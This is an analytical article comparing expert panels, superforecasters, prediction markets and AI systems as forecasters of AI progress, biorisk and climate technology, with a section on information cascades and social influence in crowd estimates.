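The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and domain experts, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

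Domain experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions were about benchmarks: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long passages). The experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that models later reached, and the superforecasters had assigned 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given a 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across all four questions, the experts assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

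It would be easy to conclude that knowledge of AI beats general forecasting skill. The climate questions complicate this, because there the forecasters made the opposite mistake:

- Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50.
- Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

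The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Their advantage on AI may therefore reflect real knowledge, or just the optimism of people who work on a technology. The four AI questions, three of them about language models, are not enough to tell which.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a much larger gain than choosing one group over the other would give.

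Two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The group's median forecast may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts more of the same will score well on such questions but miss a breakthrough.

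Sylak-Glassman and colleagues warned in 2016 that extending trends works poorly for technologies with fast development cycles, because the technology may mature before a trend is clear. Benchmarks have partly solved this problem, since a new model can add a data point every few weeks. The Cybench forecasters went wrong partly by ignoring such a trend. Anyone who pays for a panel or a market should at least check that its forecasts are better than a trend line fitted to past results.

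The organisers also found no clear sign that people who are accurate over two or three years hold distinctive views about the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. This limits how much track-record weighting can help with questions about existential risk, because giving more weight to accurate forecasters barely changes the combined estimate if they hold the same range of views as inaccurate ones.

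The lack of a link could also be partly due to measurement. Atanasov and colleagues caution that studies with fewer questions may identify the best forecasters less reliably, and luck plays a large part in a ranking from 38 questions. The next batch of questions, which resolves in 2030, will give a better test. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the domain experts put it at 9%.

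### How LEAP's experts answer and change their minds

Members of LEAP, the institute's current panel, forecast a quantity by giving a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. For example, the experts' median forecast was that generative AI will assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, with a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%. Members also explain their answers, and the experts' explanations average 92 words.

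Asking experts for percentiles lets the organisers tell whether a wide spread of forecasts comes from each expert being unsure or from confident experts disagreeing. Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%. A single median leaves out both kinds of variation. For example, when asked whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%.

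Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts in the first three surveys, so profession doesn't explain these disagreements. The public expected slower progress than the experts on most questions. Its median forecast for the FrontierMath score by 2030 was 50%, compared with 75% for the experts.

Like the AI Digest survey, LEAP gave its members a starting figure that later proved too low. The figure was an estimate that generative AI assisted with 2% of US work hours, and the researchers who produced it have since revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%. The members' forecast of 18% was nine times the original estimate but only about four times the midpoint of the new range. Experts who reasoned from a growth rate might have forecast a much higher number if they had seen the revision.

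In April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about where AI would rank on the "Technological Richter Scale", which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the two groups. The public's average barely changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25.

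The average forecast changed little, but many individual forecasts changed more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, while 11% lowered theirs by as much. These two groups apparently drew opposite conclusions about AI's importance from the same nine months of news.

In the same survey, the experts' median year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 2050. The institute defined this as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date assumes that the technology arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Together, the two figures imply a chance of about 40% by 2050, rather than 50%. The outcome would also depend on whether a majority of LEAP members agreed that the technology existed, so the forecasters were partly predicting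 their own future opinions.

### LEAP's forecasts against events

LEAP is too young to have many resolved questions, but by December 2026 events had caught up with several of its forecasts.

| Subject | Median expert forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
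| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 40.7% by the end of 2025 |
| AI beats superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark | 2030 | Probably level by July 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem | 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 | Two problems solved with AI in autumn 2026 |

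The programming forecast failed fastest. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the median expert's forecast for 2030 almost as soon as the survey closed. A reader's comment makes the miss look smaller by pointing out that the hard set had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one each, or three in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the experts had in effect predicted two.

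The task-length forecast uses a measure from the research organisation METR, which times how long human experts need for each software task. The best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, 18 minutes short of the experts' median. Companies have released stronger models since then, so both medians were almost certainly too low.

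FrontierMath is harder to judge. The best score rose by about 17 points in 2025. If it kept rising at that rate, it would pass 75% around early 2028, roughly two years earlier than the experts forecast. AI has made great progress in mathematics during 2026, which makes an earlier date more likely.

The forecasts for when AI would beat a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark, also seem too late. The experts' median year was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute said AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters. The milestone may still be ahead, since it requires AI to beat the baseline rather than match it. Good Judgment adds that many of the people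 who gave early dates thought the benchmark favoured AI and that passing it wouldn't mean much.

On both the METR and ForecastBench questions, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. They predicted that AI would first succeed at eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while the experts said 2030. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts. They may have learned from that failure, but in the institute's first four surveys, experts still tended to expect more progress when the two groups disagreed.

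The largest surprise was how soon AI solved two Millennium Prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. If the LEAP question resolves as yes, the experts' median forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040 will have Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. Treating these scores as three separate results would count one event three times.

Checking forecasts before their deadlines also tends to make the forecasters look too cautious. The best score on a fixed benchmark can rise but never fall, so results can prove a forecast too low within weeks but can't prove one too high until the deadline. LEAP's experts expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. That may be far too high, but nothing that happened in 2026 could prove it. A fair judgment of whether the panel is too cautious has to wait until the questions on which it may have been too bold are resolved.

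### Why nobody can rank these records

Two comparisons seem to favor open forecasting. If both 2027 questions about the Millennium problems resolve as yes, the Manifold traders' 27% will earn a Brier score of 0.53 and the LEAP experts' 10% will earn 0.81, where lower is better. The AI Digest volunteers were also almost exactly right about FrontierMath, while the 2022 tournament's experts and superforecasters missed badly on MATH.

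Neither comparison is fair. The two Millennium forecasts differ in date and wording, and both depend on the same event. The AI Digest volunteers forecast one year ahead, and some had already seen o3. The tournament's participants forecast up to three years ahead, before ChatGPT was released. If the volunteers had answered in 2022, they might have been just as wrong.

| Record | Forecasters | Forecasts made | Time to resolution | Reported result |
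|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciCast | Open to anyone | 2014–2015 | Months to years | "Up to 40%" better than unnamed benchmarks |
| Metaculus | Open to anyone | Up to about 2023 | Varied | Brier score and CRPS |
| AI Digest | Open to anyone, mostly newcomers to AI | Around the end of 2024 | One year | Median and outcome |
| 2022 tournament | Invited experts and superforecasters | 2022 | Up to three years | Standard deviations from the median participant |
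| LEAP | Invited experts and superforecasters | Since 2025 | Months to decades | Few resolved questions |

The measures in the last column can't be compared with one another. Nobody can convert a percentage improvement on an unknown benchmark into a Brier score, or compare a Brier score with a distance in standard deviations. A median forecast of $16 billion shows how far the group was from $30.4 billion, but not whether its members thought $30 billion was possible.

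The questions differ as much as the measures do. Metaculus included laws and company strategy, AI Digest concentrated on skills relevant to AI research, and the tournament ranged from bioweapons to hydrogen. Optimists will look skilled if most of the questions are about AI benchmarks and foolish if most are about carbon capture. The forecasters differ too, and in the comparison by Atanasov and colleagues, differences between forecasters mattered more than whether they used a market or a poll. A difference between LEAP and Metaculus could therefore come entirely from who took part.

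A fair comparison would need identical questions as well as random assignment and equal prizes. An organiser could post the questions from LEAP's next monthly survey on a market and a prediction poll the same day, and keep each group from seeing the others' answers.

The organiser would score the market price from the day the panel answered, so that both methods are compared on the same information. A second score based on later prices would show how much continuous trading adds. Both scores should appear beside those of the two mechanical rules from the 2022 tournament, because a method that is less accurate than a trend line isn't worth using. The questions should also include technologies that often disappoint, so that forecasters can't score well just by being optimistic about AI.

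Such a test would need many more questions than the existing records have. Suppose one system's Brier score is better by 0.02 on average, and the difference on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.15. With 38 questions, the standard error would be 0.024, which is larger than the advantage. The organiser would need about 225 independent questions for the advantage to be twice the standard error. Questions about AI are rarely independent, so the real number would be higher.

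## Gaps in expertise

Forecasts about technology draw on three kinds of knowledge that one person rarely combines. The first is technical understanding, such as a virologist's knowledge of why a cell culture keeps dying. The second is forecasting skill, which means knowing how often similar things have happened and turning that into a sensible probability. The third is private information, such as the test scores of an unreleased AI model, which is known only within a company or agency.

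Open websites usually have many skilled forecasters, at least among their regulars, but may have few people with technical understanding of a narrow subject. Expert panels usually have that understanding but lack forecasting skill, as the poor calibration scores of most experts in Cooke's studies suggest. Neither gets much private information. For example, an AI company's employee on a panel may have to withhold whatever the employer keeps secret. Markets let insiders profit from using what they know, but this creates other problems.

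Suppose thirty people estimate the chance that an AI model will pass a certain test this year. Twenty-seven know only what is in the news and say 20%. The other three understand a recent technical advance and say 90%.

| How the answers combine | Group forecast |
|---|---|
| Median | 20% |
| Mean | 27% |
| Track-record weights, each of the three counts five times as much as the others | 45% |
| Track-record weights, each of the three counts half as much as the others | 24% |
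| Market, each of the three stakes five times as much as the others | 45% |

The median would stay at 20% even if the three specialists said 99%. Weighting forecasters by track record helps only if the three already have a good record. Specialists who are new to the site, or who did badly on its election questions, may get less weight than everyone else.

The market figure is based on the assumption that the price is an average of beliefs weighted by money. The three don't need a track record, because they can increase their own weight by staking more. But three equally confident people who were wrong would also move the price to 45%.

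Hanson's automated market maker can respond more strongly. With b = 100, the three could together push the price from 20% to 90% for about 208 units. The other 27 would then think the contract far too expensive and sell it, unless they ran out of money or began to wonder what the three knew.

A formula for combining forecasts cannot add knowledge that nobody in the group has. If the three had not taken part, every method would have given 20%. Averaging also preserves any mistake that most members share.

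### A virology test that AI had already passed

Some questions need technical understanding of two fields at once. For example, whether AI will help somebody cause an epidemic depends on biology and on how fast AI improves. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about this in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind ChatGPT.

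The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* drew its experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of these experts, 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research, 24% only in biosecurity and 17% only in laboratory research. Most had a doctorate.

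The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained some ability. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. The median expert's estimate for that scenario rose fivefold, to 1.5%. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

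The test is hard even for specialists. Experts scored 21.1% on its text-only questions, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model. The median participant in the 2025 study didn't expect AI to match the top team until the 2030s. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare OpenAI's o3 model with the teams. They found that o3 already matched the best team as of April 2025, before the study came out that July.

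AI had probably passed a second of the thirteen thresholds too, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

The experts also thought safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's restrictions) and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

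The error about dates concerned AI more than biology. A virologist can judge how hard a question is for a colleague, but that doesn't help much in predicting when a language model will answer it. The superforecasters' skill with probabilities didn't make up for the missing knowledge of AI. AI specialists might have done better, though they had underestimated AI on other benchmarks. The study had no separate group of them for comparison.

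The mistake about dates also affected the estimate of risk. A reader who took 0.3% as the experts' view in July 2025 was relying on a forecast made before the experts knew that one of their own warning signs had appeared. The right figure wasn't necessarily 1.5%, because part of the fivefold rise could reflect the experts' surprise. They had expected the result in the 2030s, so seeing it this early may have suggested to them that AI would improve much faster at everything else by 2028.

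### When the experts expected too much

A later study showed forecasters making the opposite mistake. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory attempting tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with few instructions. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some with biosecurity restrictions removed. The main outcome measured was the share of each group that completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

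Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents, median | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The medians of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. Of the 15 most accurate respondents, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists.

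The virologists' forecast was 23 points too high even for novices who had no AI. Their median forecasts with and without AI differed by ten points, and the superforecasters' differed by eight, so both groups expected AI to help by about the same amount. The virologists' extra error was in estimating how well beginners cope in a laboratory, which is within their expertise. Perhaps experienced virologists forget how often they failed when they were learning to grow cells.

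The comparison between groups is noisy. There were only 17 virologists, and the gap between their forecast for the AI group and everyone else's narrowly missed statistical significance. The trial's percentages are also based on only about five successes without AI and four with it. The trial can't rule out a small benefit from AI, though a success rate of 40% would have been obvious.

The two studies are compatible because the virology test measures knowledge, while the trial measured whether people could apply such knowledge in hands-on work. Forecasters underestimated AI's progress on the test and overestimated its practical help in the laboratory. A panel that treats a test score as a measure of danger can therefore make both errors, which won't necessarily cancel out.

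Respondents may have overcorrected after seeing the result. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025, so a repeat would be a good test of whether respondents overcorrected.

### Who volunteers and who accepts

Open systems attract people who enjoy forecasting or care about the topic, and most of them don't stay. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, 54 of the 1,130 human entrants answered more than 75% of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research. On questions that attract few forecasters, a few regulars can decide the group's answer.

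Closed panels consist of people the organiser can find who agree to take part. The biological-risk study recruited partly at workshops on AI and biosecurity, whose attendees are probably more worried about AI than the average biologist. The median for all 46 experts therefore depends partly on how many came from workshops and how many from laboratories.

How much this matters depends on the size of the group and whether forecasts are combined using the mean or the median. In LEAP, people with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of respondents, twice their share of invitees. Suppose they all gave some AI risk a 60% chance and everyone else gave it 20%. Their higher response rate would raise the mean from about 26% to 31% and leave the median at 20%. If people with these ties made up three-quarters of respondents to an open survey and gave the same forecast, the median would be 60%.

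LEAP could check for this problem because it had a list of the people who declined. An open website has no such list, so its operators can't know what the people who never joined would have said. Even LEAP's check covers only the recorded characteristics of the experts the institute thought to invite.

Organisers can also correct a group's answers for a known bias. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), for example, adjusts the forecasts of a panel of political scientists for past pessimism and shows them beside forecasts from Metaculus and three AI systems. Organisers need a history of resolved questions to make this correction, and they have to assume that the bias hasn't changed. If biologists who overestimated novices in the laboratory had adjusted all their forecasts downwards, they would have been even further off about the virology test.

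### Which remedies work

Some of the best evidence on selecting forecasters by their record comes from Metaculus contests between AI programs, or bots, and ten professional forecasters. Metaculus pools each side's forecasts and compares the two teams. A score of zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. In the summer 2026 contest, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

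Metaculus had found the same pattern in the spring. It chose the top bots using separate questions, so a lucky run on the test questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. The best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. Metaculus uses the median for yes-or-no questions, so the good bots in a large team had little effect on its forecast, like the three informed people among thirty.

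The contest ranked the bots on about 200 separate questions, and few panels can ask that many. Screening by qualifications is easier, but the virologists' forecasts of the laboratory trial suggest that it is less reliable.

An organiser can give everyone the same briefing pack of evidence, which should help most when the missing knowledge is public. Parry and colleagues came close to testing this. Three months after their first survey, they showed 65 of the respondents the trial's results and each other's forecasts, and asked again about the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved much closer together. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

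Closer agreement may come from better evidence or from a wish to fit in, and this design can't separate the two. A briefing pack can also give everyone the same error, as happened with the outdated revenue figure in the AI Digest survey. The most useful page for the biological-risk panel would probably have been a chart of AI scores on biology tests over time.

The 2022 tournament had superforecasters and domain experts discuss the questions and revise their forecasts in separate groups, then merged the groups for a second debate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the resulting forecasts as the best available estimates of future biological catastrophe, because people with good forecasting records had heard from specialists and had a motive to be accurate.

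Superforecasters and specialists in the tournament (XPT) still disagreed after debating. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the superforecasters generally saw less risk of biological catastrophe than the specialists did. The two groups' medians were closest on natural pathogens, at 1% for the superforecasters and 0.85% for the specialists.

A mixed panel is more useful if the organiser publishes each group's answers. In the laboratory study, the overall median for novices with AI was 27%. A reader who saw only that number wouldn't know that the superforecasters and virologists disagreed widely, with one group at 16% and the other at 40%.

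Panels can pay busy specialists for their time, but those specialists still need their employers' permission to share secrets. Although LEAP pays its experts, staff of the top AI labs were still underrepresented among those who answered.

An organiser who can hire only three virologists may get more from them as advisers than as three of thirty forecasters. They could explain what a test measures and which step usually fails, and leave the probabilities to people with better forecasting records. Stastny and Lehner's study supports this division of labour, since readers of intelligence reports often made more accurate forecasts than those in the reports.

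As in the 2022 tournament, giving more weight to accurate forecasters would have changed the outbreak forecasts little. The 15 respondents who best predicted the laboratory trial put the risk at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. The middle half of all respondents' forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI offers another way to fill gaps, if it forecasts well enough. The best-known measure is ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. It reports scores on a scale where answering 50% to everything earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. The economist Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as of this autumn:

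- Superforecasters: 68.9
- Best specialised AI system: 68.8
- Ordinary people: 62.8
- Language models without special preparation: just over 61

A score of 69 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10, so both leaders are much better than a coin toss but far from perfect.

In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median, the first time a named AI system had done so. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated from results up to October 2025 and projected parity in November 2026, so AI reached it about four months early.

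The institute acknowledges the main weaknesses of the comparison. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, and the AI systems have answered different ones since. The two sets are linked by a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which becomes less reliable over time. The institute considers the results more consistent with a tie than with a win for AI. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

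Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, thinks the same results show little about how its forecasters perform at their best. In *Not So Fast*, the company objects that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its own superforecasters discuss questions and revise their answers. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it adds that about eight people answered each question, while even its smallest commercial projects use at least 16. It also says that AI has not matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though it admits the sample is small.

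Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. But the pseudonymous analyst Dominus points out in *The Copier Line* (2026) that the superforecasters saw prices too. On market questions, the benchmark's own simple AI models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9. At least for these simple models, nearly all the skill on market questions came from the market price. After allowing for the number of entries tested, Dominus found none that had demonstrably beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

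The Metaculus contests avoid some of these problems, because professionals and bots answer the same new questions in the same season and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The ten best bots scored −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last two scores were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

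The live contests therefore address Good Judgment's objection to the two-year-old human scores, but not its point about teamwork, because Metaculus formed its teams by pooling separate forecasts. On short-term questions, the best AI systems are now about as good as a pooled group of professional forecasters.

### What AI forecasters add

AI mainly supplies forecasting skill, quickly and at low cost. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that an AI can do a week of a human forecaster's research in half an hour and base almost every step on past frequencies. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI system took five minutes and $8 to forecast whether respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It put the chance at 7% and cited 212 sources. Hiring superforecasters for such a question could cost tens of thousands of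 dollars.

Expert panels could keep their experts and give them AI assistants. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model than current ones, made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. A virologist with a current AI system might at least have checked how often beginners succeed at similar laboratory work.

AI also has much of the published technical knowledge that open crowds lack. On a newer test of laboratory work with human pathogens, every model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* beat the human experts' reference score. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used language models in place of a Delphi panel, which cut the time needed from months to minutes. In one comparison, the AI panel's answers were closer to a human panel's than two human panels' answers were to each other. But an AI panel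 can match human experts and still be wrong. One that faithfully imitated the virologists would also have predicted that 40% of novices would succeed.

AI forecasters are less proven on conditional questions, such as how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI matched expert virologists. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Researchers Alexander consulted thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the best superforecasters. Systems built on the same few models may also make the same mistakes, so adding more systems won't necessarily help.

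Forecasters have a poor record on AI itself. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Anyone at OpenAI who knew how its work on the Navier–Stokes problem was going had information that no AI forecaster could have found by searching the web.

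## Copying and information cascades

Pooling forecasts works because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If forecasters copy each other or rely on the same source, they make the same mistake and pooling can't remove it. In the extreme case, an information cascade, people follow earlier answers and ignore their own evidence, so later answers add no information.

### How sensible people end up copying

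Suppose forecasters take turns predicting whether a company will release a product this year, and yes and no start out equally likely. Each has one private clue, which points to the right answer two times in three. They can see the earlier answers but not the clues behind them.

The first forecaster follows their own clue. If the second forecaster's clue contradicts the first answer, the evidence is tied, and the simplest assumption is that the second forecaster also follows their own clue. So if the first two forecasters both say yes, both had yes clues. A third forecaster with a no clue then has two clues for yes and one against, and sensibly says yes. But the third forecaster would have said yes with either clue, so the fourth learns nothing from that answer. The fourth is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone who follows, so a hundred people may say yes based on only two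 clues.

The first two forecasters are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and disagree with probability 4/9. When they disagree, their clues cancel and the next two start over. A pair that agrees is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five, however many people join. The chance that no cascade has started after ten forecasters is only 2%.

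If the same people voted without seeing each other's answers, the majority in a group of 11 would be wrong about 12% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 less than 0.1%.

Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, give a general formula. If a clue is right with probability q, and a forecaster with tied evidence follows their own clue with probability β, the chance of a wrong cascade is

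(1 − q)(1 − βq) / (1 − 2βq(1 − q)).

With q = 2/3 and β = 1, this is 1/5, or 20%. If forecasters with tied evidence toss a coin instead, it rises to 2/7, or about 29%.

Copying makes sense for the followers because they are right 80% of the time, compared with 67% for someone who relies on a private clue alone. But it keeps the group from learning the followers' own clues.

### Why probabilities weaken the effect

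Forecasters who give probabilities reveal more than those who say yes or no. Suppose five people receive the clues below, and each updates correctly on the forecast before theirs.

| Forecaster | Private clue | Odds of yes | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Second | Yes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Third | No | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Fourth | No | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Fifth | No | 1 to 2 | 33% |

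If the five people could only answer yes or no, all of them would have said yes. Because they give probabilities, others can infer the third person's clue from the drop from 80% to 67%, and the last forecast is based on all five clues.

A website can still lose this information when it combines the forecasts. Their median is 67% and their mean is 59%, but the evidence as a whole supports 33%. Both averages count the first two clues repeatedly, because every later forecast includes them. Giving recent forecasts more weight, as Metaculus does, would lower the median to 50%. The median would reach 33% only if some of the early forecasters updated their forecasts.

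Markets also give people a reason to reveal contrary evidence. After the first two yes clues, the price should be 80%. A trader who then gets a no clue puts the probability at 67%. On Hanson's automated market maker with b = 100, that trader can expect to earn about 5 units by selling until the price falls to 67%, and nothing by accepting the price of 80%.

These forecasters know how reliable each clue is, and they know that no two people have the same one. Real forecasters don't know whether a forecast of 80% reflects two separate clues or one newspaper article that two people read. They may also round away a small change, or decide that 5 units of play money aren't worth the effort. Some scoring systems also reward copying. Christian Williams of Metaculus has acknowledged that a user who always copied the community forecast would score well on the site's measure of baseline accuracy.

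### Cascades in the laboratory

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the basic model with coloured balls. Six people each saw one private draw from an urn, then guessed in turn which of two urns it came from, earning money for a correct guess. Each draw had a two-in-three chance of pointing to the right urn. According to Goeree and colleagues, a cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of the 45 rounds, and formed but broke in another 27%.

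When people followed the crowd, their reasons may not have been the ones the theory gives. In their own experiment, reported in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than correct updating did.

Sequences of six people are too short to show what happens after a cascade breaks, so Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 students in California. A correct guess paid $1 and a wrong one 10 cents. Only 25 of the 322 sequences had a single cascade that never broke. Sequences of 40 with the stronger clues averaged nearly four cascades, each lasting about eight guesses, whereas the theory predicts one cascade of about 37 guesses.

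Breaks in a cascade were informative, since in 84% of cases the person who broke it had drawn a ball that contradicted it. A wrong cascade that broke gave way to a right one more than 21% of the time, while right cascades gave way to wrong ones less than 6% of the time.

The basic model, in which a wrong cascade never ends, therefore overstates how long errors last when there is a steady flow of newcomers who trust their own evidence. But most of the wrong cascades that broke formed again around the same wrong answer. A website that closes a question after 40 forecasts may not have time to recover from a wrong cascade.

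### Seeing other people's estimates

Later experiments studied numerical estimates, which are closer to real forecasts. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked about Swiss geography and crime. Each student estimated every answer five times. Between estimates, they saw nothing, the group's average, or every member's estimate. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreement.

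When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates converged, but the group's error hardly changed. The truth more often lay towards the edge of the group's range, or outside it. These students still became more confident than those who had not seen other people's estimates.

A simple identity explains how individuals can improve while the group doesn't:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates.

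Suppose the true value is 50 and three people estimate 20, 40 and 60. The group's mean is 40, so its squared error is 100. The average individual squared error is 367 and the variance is 267. If everyone moves halfway towards the mean, the estimates become 30, 40 and 50. The average individual squared error falls to 167 and the variance to 67, but the group's squared error is still 100. If they move any closer to the mean, the true value will be outside their range.

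Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found a more favourable result with 1,360 people recruited online (*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, 2018). Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar, first alone and then twice more after seeing the average estimate of their contacts. They were placed in networks of 40 people, which were either decentralised, with everyone having the same number of contacts, or centralised, with one person having far more than the others.

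Across 13 decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, much as in Zurich. But the error of the group's median also fell by 12%, and that of its mean by 10%. The people who started closest to the truth changed their estimates least, so the others moved towards them. In centralised networks, the group became more accurate if the central person's estimate lay on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and less accurate if it didn't.

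Becker argues that the Zurich study was too small to detect an improvement of this size. People's estimates converged in both experiments, and the results differ only on whether the group's estimate became more accurate.

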